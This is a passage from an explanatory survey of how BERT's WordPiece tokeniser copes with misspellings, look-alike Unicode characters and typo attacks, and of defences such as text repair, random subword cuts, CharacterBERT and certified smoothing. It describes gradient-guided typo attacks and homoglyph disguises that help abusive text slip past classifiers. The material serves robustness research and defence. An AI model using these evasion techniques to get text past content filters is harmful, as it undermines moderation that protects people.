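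Splitting a word into different pieces doesn't necessarily change the model's representation of it, because BERT's layers combine the pieces and use the context. A French study from 2022 tested this with two French relatives of BERT, neither of which uses WordPiece. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that the study compared the vectors of 100 misspelt words with those of their correct forms in each of three collections of text. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for legal texts, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical texts, so the models evidently recovered only part of the connection between the misspelt and correct forms.

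### Changes that normalisation removes

BERT's tokeniser cleans up the characters before it splits the text, so some edits have no effect. For an uncased model, the main cases are:

| Change to the text | Same pieces as the original? |
|---|---|
| Capital instead of small letter | yes |
| Missing or added accent | usually |
| Tab or double space instead of a single space | yes |
| Invisible zero-width character | yes |
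| Wrong, missing or extra letter | no |
| Digit instead of a letter | no |
| Space inside a word | no |
| Similar-looking letter from another alphabet | no |
| Decorative version of a letter, such as one in a circle | no |

A cased model also treats the first two as real changes. The tokeniser can separate the accent from "é" but not the stroke from "ø", because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats some marks, such as this stroke, as part of the letter.

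The last two rows are a problem because a person may see the intended word even though the text contains a different character. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied edits that leave the displayed text looking the same or nearly the same. For example, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are different characters with almost the same shape. If the vocabulary contains the look-alike in the form WordPiece needs, WordPiece splits the word into unusual pieces. Otherwise, the whole word becomes [UNK]. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes the same two results for a BERT-based fact-checking system.

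Invisible characters are a smaller problem for BERT than look-alikes. Look-alikes harmed both a BERT model that finds names and a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but invisible characters had no effect on either. Boucher and colleagues think the models had either been trained on text containing these characters or, more likely, had tokenisers that ignore them. The second explanation fits BERT's tokeniser, which deletes such characters before splitting the text.

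However, deleting invisible characters doesn't always restore the text a reader sees. Some of them control writing direction, so a screen can show letters in a different order from the file's. If the tokeniser only deletes these control characters, the letters stay in the file's order.

Software could convert look-alikes to ordinary letters first, but Boucher and colleagues call building the necessary table a daunting task because Unicode is so large. A standard conversion called NFKC covers many decorative letters. In experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, text with such formatting reduced accuracy by 61% with multilingual BERT's tokeniser, but by only 11% with XGLM's, which applies NFKC. However, NFKC also removes real distinctions, such as the one between a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2, and it doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones.

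Misspellings and look-alike characters can also help abusive text get past automatic filters. Anyone who can edit a tokeniser's vocabulary file can change what the model receives without altering the text.

### Typos in important words

Sun and colleagues measured how much typos harm a BERT sentiment classifier on the 872 film-review sentences of the SST development set. Their program imitates typing mistakes, such as a neighbouring key, a missing or doubled letter, two letters in the wrong order, or a common misspelling from a list on Wikipedia. It works as follows:

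1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for each piece, and find the piece with the largest gradient. The loss measures how wrong the output is.
2. Go back to the word that contains this piece and generate several typos for it.
3. Run the classifier on each version. If one of them gets the wrong label, stop.
4. Otherwise, keep one of the typos and start again, up to a limit of K typos.

The first two steps apply the maximum rule for combining piece scores, which favours split words. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also put typos in the word with the smallest gradient and in random words. These are the percentages of sentences that the classifier still labelled correctly:

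| Typos allowed (K) | Largest gradient | Smallest gradient | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

(Another table in the paper gives 70.3 instead of 69.0 for one typo in the most important word.)

One well-placed typo lowers accuracy by 23.9 points, while ten typos in the least important words lower it by only 9. The resulting 69.0% accuracy is close to the worst case, because the program tries several typos and only one has to work. An accidental typo in an important word should therefore lower accuracy less.

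With seven or more typos, placing them at random does more harm than placing them by gradient. Sun and colleagues explain that by then the words with the largest gradients already contain typos. The program keeps choosing these words, and changing them further has no effect, so accuracy stays at 53.0%. Random placement keeps reaching new words. In a sentence of 17 words, ten random picks reach about eight different words, even with repeats allowed. A gradient method that had to choose a new word each time might well have kept doing more harm than random placement, so the result doesn't mean that unimportant words matter more.

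The 39.3% is also lower than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Typos that only hid the words would push accuracy no lower than about 50%. Accuracy can fall further here because a sentence counts as an error if any of the typos flips its label. For the same reason, the 53.0% probably doesn't show that the classifier was guessing, although Sun and colleagues describe it as almost chance level.

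Among typos, extra letters did the least harm. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because they often barely change how the word is split, as in "applee" for "apple". Hitting a neighbouring key did the most harm, since it can produce rare strings such as "9wn" for "own".

People are less likely to notice the typos that affect BERT most. Ten people looked at 100 of the altered sentences for three seconds each and reported whether they saw a typo. Each sentence had up to five. On average, they noticed a typo in 41 of the 100 sentences when the typos were in the least important words, but in only 19 when they were in the most important ones. Sun and colleagues think that errors in very familiar words stand out. One sentence began "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which looks strange to a reader but didn't change BERT's answer. The sentences with typos in important words may also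 have had fewer typos, probably only one or two in many cases, because the program stops as soon as BERT's answer changes.

Typos reduced performance more in question answering than in sentiment analysis. One typo in the most important word of a question reduced BERT's exact-match score on SQuAD from 80.4 to 23.6, and one in a random word reduced it to 35.6. A review sentence often contains several words that indicate the same label, while a question may depend on a single name.

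### Is WordPiece the cause?

Kumar and colleagues blame WordPiece for BERT's trouble with misspellings. They replaced randomly chosen characters in three datasets with neighbours on the keyboard, fine-tuned BERT on part of the altered text and tested it on the rest. IMDB and SST-2 are sentiment tasks, scored by F1. STS-B is a sentence-similarity task, scored by correlation with human ratings. The second column of the table gives the estimated share of five-letter words with at least one error, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ when a share p of the characters is altered.

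| Altered characters | Five-letter words with an error | IMDB | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The scores fall steeply, but a noise level of 10% misspells about two in five words of this length. Any classifier would lose information at that rate, whatever its tokeniser. The errors were also in the training data, so the lower scores reflect both worse training and harder test texts.

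To test the tokeniser, Kumar and colleagues replaced WordPiece with two alternatives on STS-B. One split the text only at spaces, and the other cut it into stretches of up to six characters:

| Tokeniser | No errors | 5% of characters altered | 10% altered | 15% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Up to six characters | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Spaces only | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

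(At 20%, this comparison gives WordPiece 0.39, while the main results give it 0.29, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

WordPiece did best at every error level, but the comparison was unfair to the alternatives. BERT had learned vectors only for WordPiece's vocabulary, and the researchers didn't pre-train it again. Many of the new units were not in that vocabulary and became [UNK], so the alternatives were already far behind on text without errors. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving BERT a tokeniser it wasn't pre-trained with, and can't be used to work out how much of the harm from misspellings is due to WordPiece.

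Comparing WordPiece with splitting only at spaces bears on whether misleading fragments such as `nat` are worse than no information. When text is split only at spaces, every misspelling outside the vocabulary becomes [UNK]. If fragments did more harm than [UNK], WordPiece's lead should shrink as errors increase. The lead was 0.20 without errors, 0.16 at 5%, 0.24 at 10% and 0.07 at 15%, so there is no clear trend until all the scores are low. However, according to Sperduti and Moreo, an earlier study by Yang and Gao (2019) found that misspellings harmed BERT much more than adding or removing whole words. This suggests that a misspelt word can be worse than a missing one, although the comparison depends on how many words each kind of noise affected.

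Sun and colleagues also suspected that the splitting was the cause, and compared BERT with two older classifiers that don't use WordPiece. One took a fixed vector for each whole word from a table called GloVe, and the other also used vectors for short strings of characters. One typo in an important word lowered BERT's score by 22.6 points, but lowered the older classifiers' scores by only 6.4 and 5.9. However, the program had chosen these typos because they fooled BERT. Typos chosen to fool the older classifiers might have harmed them much more. The older classifiers' scores stayed within a point of each other throughout, so the character vectors made little difference.

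### Models with other tokenisers

WordPiece doesn't seem to be the main cause, because models with other tokenisers don't appear to cope much better. Sperduti and Moreo's survey describes a 2021 evaluation by Moradi and Samwald of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on five kinds of task. RoBERTa uses byte-level BPE, XLNet uses SentencePiece, and ELMo builds its word vectors from characters. All four models did noticeably worse on misspelt text, and RoBERTa lost 33% of its accuracy in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis.

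The survey also covers the large language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both did worse with misspellings, but GPT-4, released in 2023, was much less sensitive to them than the other models tested. In an earlier comparison on question answering, artificial misspellings did slightly more harm on average than real typing errors. Results such as those from Sun's and Kumar's teams may therefore overstate the harm from everyday typos.

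These models differ in size, training data and much else. Altıntaş and colleagues removed most of these differences by training 14 language models with the same architecture, the same starting weights and the same mix of training data, but with 14 different tokenisers. Each model has about a billion parameters outside its table of vectors. They tested the models on 40 easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, each in several altered versions. The table shows the share of its accuracy that a model lost:

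| Tokeniser | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Spelling errors, English | Spelling errors, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 (byte-level BPE) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

"Noise" includes typos, missing spaces and errors from scanning. TokenMonster is a tokeniser that looks ahead before it decides on a cut.

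In English, WordPiece did slightly worse than average, losing 18% of its accuracy to spelling errors. ByT5 still lost 14%, even though it has no long pieces to break up, so most of the loss in English seems to come from the errors themselves rather than from WordPiece in particular. In Turkish, however, WordPiece lost 41%, the most of all 14 tokenisers and about four times as much as ByT5. A Turkish word often carries several suffixes, so one wrong letter can disturb more information.

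Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cutting method, because the tokenisers also differ in their vocabularies, the languages they cover and how they normalise text. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary has 110,000 pieces, about four times as many as English BERT's. The models in the experiment generate text, so a fine-tuned BERT classifier may react differently.

Models can also make errors when the original and altered words are both in the vocabulary as whole words. When "week" became "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the 14 models got the answer wrong. Each word has its own piece, so the input contained a different whole word, and these models failed to infer the right one from the context.

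A more direct test would split correctly spelt words on purpose. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* did this to study the inner workings of language models. The 2025 paper gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes `you` and `neg`. The researchers also cut the correct word into as many tokens as the typo, so that the two inputs differ in spelling but not in length. For a BERT classifier, one could compare three inputs:

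- the correct word in its normal pieces
- the correct word, cut into as many pieces as the typo
- the typo in its normal pieces.

The fall in accuracy from the first input to the second would measure the effect of splitting, and the fall from the second to the third would measure the remaining effect of the wrong letters. The second input must be given to the model as piece IDs, since WordPiece would never produce it from text. The test would also need several ways of splitting each word, since BERT may find some easier to interpret than others with the same number of pieces.

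## Can a different tokeniser or training method protect words?

Misspelt and disguised words are hard for BERT-style classifiers because WordPiece splits them into unfamiliar pieces. A defender can correct the text before tokenisation, train the model on several ways of splitting the same word, or use a model that builds each word from its letters. None of these defences stops an attacker who swaps in correctly spelt synonyms. Adversarial training gives some protection against such swaps, and a few methods come with a mathematical guarantee.

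### Repairing the text first

Unicode normalisation, such as NFKC, is the cheapest repair, but look-alikes from other alphabets need a special table or a trained model.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, compared five ways of restoring disguised text. They collected 325,580 sentences from scam emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. In 26,591 of them, the scammers had disguised some of the letters, mainly vowels. The researchers used a program to disguise letters in the rest. The table shows the percentage of words that were correct after restoration, counting words that nobody had disguised:

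| Method | Real disguises | Artificial disguises | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alikes | 55.2 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Image recognition of each character | 65.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 | 52.0 |
| Spell checker | 89.1 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| BERT with single characters as tokens | 99.8 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

The look-alike table lacks many of the characters. It also converts each character to only one letter, although the same character can stand for different letters in different words. GPT-4o mini refused to process about 13% of the sentences because of their content. The measure compares words position by position, so one extra word makes all the later ones count as wrong. On a measure that ignores word order, GPT-4o mini came second, ahead of the spell checker.

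The character-level BERT was trained on 60% of the sentences. When it was trained on only 1%, or about 270 sentences, its accuracy fell to 56% on the combined set but was still 97% on the real emails. The real emails are therefore probably very repetitive, and a scam with new wording could be harder to restore.

Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, describe a method that needs no training on disguised text:

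1. Compare each typed word with every piece in BERT's vocabulary, using a version of the Levenshtein distance that can also match part of a word. Convert the distances into probabilities, so that close matches are likely.
2. Hide one position at a time and have BERT predict it from the context. Multiply BERT's probabilities by those from the first step.
3. If there are several ways to divide the text into pieces, use the language model GPT to choose the most natural result.

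If "nature" and "native" are the only candidates for "natuee" in "human natuee", their edit distances of one and two give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If BERT's probabilities from the context were 0.30 and 0.01 (numbers I invented), the products would be 0.219 and 0.003, so "nature" would be the clear choice.

Keller and colleagues tested BERT-Defense on 400 sentences with typos, missing vowels, shuffled letters and other changes. When each sentence had one randomly chosen type of change, the corrected sentences scored 0.68 for similarity to the original meaning, compared with 0.44 for a spell checker and 0.38 for a neural network trained on typos. But it took 8 seconds per sentence, about six times as long as the spell checker, and introduced slightly more errors into clean text.

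Its mistakes can also be hard to spot. It turned "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" into "two large dogs rolling in the grass", but the dogs in the original sentence were running. An explanation of the classifier's decision could then highlight "rolling", a word the writer never typed. Software that repairs text should record which typed word each new word came from, and show the typed word to the user.

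Both studies measured how well the methods restored text, but neither ran a classifier on the result. Keller and colleagues cite Pruthi and others (2019), who found that correcting words before classification can work much better than training on altered text. But correction can also remove useful information. Sperduti and Moreo note that people lengthen words such as "wow" for emphasis that a sentiment classifier might need, and that normalising text can erase dialect.

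### Training on random cuts

A model that has seen only one cut of each word may do badly when a typo produces another. Subword regularisation is a training method that cuts the same word differently each time it comes up. It is simple to add to WordPiece. In *MaxMatch-Dropout*, the tokeniser searches for the longest match as usual but ignores each match with probability q. The text implies that single characters are exempt, since it says that q = 1 splits every word into characters. (The printed algorithm has no such exemption and would return [UNK].)

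With the toy vocabulary from the first section, "hugs" has five possible cuts. These are their probabilities under the method:

| Cut | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hug` `##s` | 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| `hu` `##gs` | 0 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| `hu` `##g` `##s` | 0 | 0.009 | 0.125 |
| `h` `##u` `##gs` | 0 | 0.009 | 0.125 |
| `h` `##u` `##g` `##s` | 0 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

The gains for BERT on ordinary English text were small. Across seven classification tasks, the average score rose by 0.4 points, and the improvement was statistically significant only on the two tasks with Amazon reviews. On film-review sentences, accuracy rose from 90.97% to 91.07%. The main experiments did not include misspelt or attacked text.

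Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robustness in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, but on language models that generate text and use BPE. Most of their experiments use questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o". They compared several ways of cutting text into tokens at random. An existing method repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can't produce every possible cut. For example, it can't cut "revolution" into `re`, `vol` and `ution`, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Their own method, Uniform-K, is equally likely to choose any cut that has a given number of extra splits.

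After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama model with about a billion parameters answered 94.0% of the spelling questions correctly with normal token splits and 64.2% with random ones. An attacker who could choose the splits reduced accuracy to 6.1% without changing a letter. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, at one extra split per token, the model scored 94.8% with normal splits, 97.6% with random ones and 69.6% under attack. Smaller pieces make it easier to answer questions about letters, so Uniform-K could help less with sentiment or topic classification.

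The attack isn't a threat to a BERT classifier that accepts only text, because WordPiece always cuts the same text in the same way. For BERT, it matters more whether training on random cuts also helps with typos. Steger and colleagues have a little evidence from a model with 50 million parameters, tested on the questions of Altıntaş and colleagues. Pre-training on random cuts raised accuracy from 29% to 41% on questions with keyboard typos, but lowered it from 59% to 41% on questions with contractions. Each group has about 40 questions, so these changes amount to five and seven questions. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%.

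Random cuts also made the small model worse at predicting normal text, raising its perplexity from 29.8 to 53.1, because it had learned to predict unusual pieces as well. Fine-tuning a classifier on random cuts avoids this problem, since the model only has to predict a label.

### What the theorem assumes

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a model's output can move when the cut changes:

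‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ ≤ √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here s₁ and s₂ are two ways of splitting the same text into tokens, k is the largest number of tokens that may differ between them, W is the table of token vectors, and d is the dimension of each vector. C₁ and C₂ depend on the model's other weights. The proof assumes a one-layer model, bounded token vectors, and activation functions whose output never changes by more than their input.

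It also treats a new tokenisation as replacing at most k tokens, each in its own position. But splitting a token shifts all the later ones. If a tokeniser split "service" in two in "the service focuses on lossless audio", every position from the second onwards would hold a different token. The √k in the formula therefore doesn't follow when the tokenisations differ in length, which is the case that matters here.

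Even where the limit holds, it doesn't show that training on random cuts helps, because the formula depends on training only through the weights. The evidence for a benefit comes from the experiments, one of which found that different cuts of a word had more similar internal vectors after such training.

### Do models cope with unusual cuts anyway?

Large language models often manage without special training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models random cuts on 20 benchmarks. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers. The table shows how much of their normal score they kept:

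| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On COPA, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, OLMo 2 fell from 93.8% to 72.4%, keeping 77% of its score but only 51% of its margin over guessing.

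Without instruction tuning, the models produced nonsense when the input was cut into single characters, although they could still identify the words. When asked to repeat an unusually cut word, Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8% of the time before instruction tuning and other post-training, and 92.0% afterwards. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word with an unusual cut, it did little better than guessing at which was misspelled, so it evidently has trouble telling unusual cuts from typos.

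There is good reason to doubt that a BERT classifier would cope as well, since it has only about 110 million parameters and the stronger of the three large models coped better. Steger and colleagues' 50-million-parameter model is much closer to BERT in size. With one extra split for every two tokens, its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, from 37.8% to 27.2% on four-option science questions and from 66% to 49% on COPA.

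WordPiece may also make the problem harder, because `less` and `##less` have separate vectors. What BERT learns about a piece at the start of a word therefore doesn't automatically apply to the same letters later in a word. But a classifier doesn't have to write fluent text, which was the main difficulty for models without instruction tuning. A direct test would be to give a fine-tuned BERT correctly spelt texts with the words split into pieces at random.

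### Building words from characters

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, replaced WordPiece with a small network that builds one vector for each word:

1. Give each character a vector of 16 numbers. A word can have up to 50 characters.
2. Slide 2,048 filters along the word. Each filter looks for a pattern in a window of one to seven characters.
3. Keep each filter's highest value, which gives 2,048 numbers for the whole word.
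4. Pass these numbers through two further layers and reduce them to 768, the size of BERT's usual vectors.

The rest of the model is the same as in BERT. A typo changes only the character windows that contain it, so filters that respond to other parts of the word can keep their values. "Inspird" should therefore get a vector fairly similar to that of "inspire", whereas WordPiece splits "inspird" into three unrelated pieces.

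CharacterBERT gives every word one vector, so an explanation needs no rule for combining subword scores. Removing a word is also simpler, since one [MASK] always replaces one word and the other words keep their positions. The definition of a word still matters. CharacterBERT probably uses BERT's pre-tokens as its words, in which case "isn't" would still have three scores.

The researchers tested misspellings on a medical dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as e-SNLI. They changed one character, or swapped two, in a given share of the words. CharacterBERT's F1 was about 5 points higher than BERT's when 40% of the test words were misspelt, and less than 1 point higher on clean text. Both models did better when the training data also contained misspellings, and CharacterBERT still scored higher.

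The advantage could be smaller on film reviews, because BERT's general vocabulary fits medical text poorly. It cuts "paracetamol" into four pieces and "choledocholithiasis" (gallstones in the bile duct) into seven. A WordPiece-style vocabulary learned from medical text keeps "paracetamol" whole and cuts the longer word into `choledoch` and `olithiasis`. About 13% of the words in a medical sample were whole in this vocabulary but split in BERT's. For specialised text, a new vocabulary might therefore remove many splits without changing the model's structure, though the model would need to be pre-trained again.

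CharacterBERT also needs its own pre-training, which took 55 hours on 16 graphics processors, compared with 26.5 hours for BERT. It took longer mainly because BERT uses the same table of vectors for its input and its predictions, and CharacterBERT has no such table. CharacterBERT predicts hidden words from a temporary list of the 100,000 most common ones, so pre-training never hides rarer words. Fine-tuning was 19% slower on average, but running the finished model was usually slightly faster.

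### Guarantees against word substitution

A certified defence proves, for a particular text, that no allowed change can flip the label. Testing a classifier against known attacks can't prove this, because a better attack may exist. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing to build a certified defence. It makes many copies of the text and replaces each word in each copy with a random word from a set of similar ones, which can include the original. The final label is the one the classifier gives most often across the copies.

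Suppose an attacker replaces a word with a synonym. The two words have largely the same set of possible replacements, so most of the random copies could also have come from the original text. If the sets for each of R changed words overlap by at least q₁, q₂, ..., q_R, the share of copies with any given label can change by at most

Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × ... × q_R

The winning label's share of the copies can fall by at most Q and the runner-up's can rise by at most Q, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is greater than 2Q. With two changed words and an overlap of 0.9 for each, Q is 0.19, so a lead of 0.40 (70% of copies against 30%) is enough. With three changed words, Q is 0.27, and the same lead is too small.

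Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word, and their method can still work for a long review because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. Words without synonyms can't change, and every member of a small group of linked synonyms has the same replacements. If 20 words each had an overlap of 0.9, Q would be 0.88, and the lead would have to be greater than 1.76, which is impossible.

On IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues certified the correct label for 87.35% of texts with a smoothed BERT. An ordinary BERT classified 91% of the reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under attack by TextFooler. Larger replacement sets overlap more but also damage the text more. With an older classifier and up to 20 replacements per word, accuracy was 88.5% and certified accuracy was 65.6%. With 100 replacements they were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%. On Amazon reviews,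 Ye and colleagues' method certified only 24.9% of texts with the older classifier.

The guarantee covers only substitutes from a fixed table of synonyms. Typos and substitutes taken from BERT's predictions can fall outside that table. The label shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, for example 1%.

### What if the guarantee counts pieces?

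Ye and colleagues replace words before the tokeniser cuts them, so the number of pieces doesn't affect their guarantee. A guarantee for a number of changed pieces would protect rare words less. To see this, consider a different kind of smoothing that shows the classifier only two randomly chosen units of the text in each copy and masks the rest. A change can affect only the copies that show it, so the lead must be more than twice their share. Take the 20-word Spanish review from earlier, which multilingual BERT cuts into 24 pieces:

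| Units | What the attacker changes | Copies that show a change | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | any one word | 10.0% | 20.0 points |
| 24 pieces | a one-piece word | 8.3% | 16.7 points |
| 24 pieces | "desagradable" (three pieces) | 23.9% | 47.8 points |

The calculation for pieces also assumes that the new word has as many pieces as the old one. If a one-piece word replaces "desagradable", all later pieces shift position, and the copies no longer match even when the changed word is hidden. Counting whole words avoids this only if a single [MASK] replaces each hidden word. With one [MASK] per piece, the number of masks would still depend on the attacker's choice of word.

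A guarantee of this kind for whole words would cover any replacement, including a typo, however many pieces the tokeniser splits it into. An added or missing space would still be a problem because it changes the number of words. Later certified methods also define changes at the word level. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers four word-level operations, including synonym substitution, and *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, randomly masks words and replaces them with similar ones.

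### The tokenisers of recent encoders

Encoders are models like BERT that turn a whole text into vectors instead of writing new text. Several developers have released new ones since 2024, and most of the well-known ones use BPE:

| Encoder | Released | Tokeniser | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 2024 | BPE, adapted from the language model OLMo | about 50,000 |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | WordPiece | about 30,000 |
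| EuroBERT | 2025 | BPE, from Llama 3 | about 128,000 |
| mmBERT | 2025 | BPE, from Gemma 2 | about 256,000 |

The BPE tokenisers in the table fall back on bytes instead of [UNK]. Their pieces also record spaces, which makes it easier to reassemble whitespace words such as "isn't". But a word at the start of a text may get a different piece from the same word after a space.

WordPiece keeps any word in its vocabulary whole, which BPE doesn't guarantee in general. Steger and colleagues report that Llama 3's tokeniser does guarantee this, because it skips the merges when the whole string is in the vocabulary. EuroBERT uses the same tokeniser, so it should benefit too. NeoBERT uses WordPiece, so its pieces also work with existing software that looks for ## marks.

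Neither a different tokeniser nor a different training method keeps a misspelt word in one piece. However, in the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, English spelling errors did less harm with GPT-2's BPE than with multilingual BERT's WordPiece. A larger vocabulary keeps more correctly spelt words whole, especially in languages other than English, but all four encoders still split some words. Explanations of their predictions therefore need character offsets and a rule for combining the pieces' scores.
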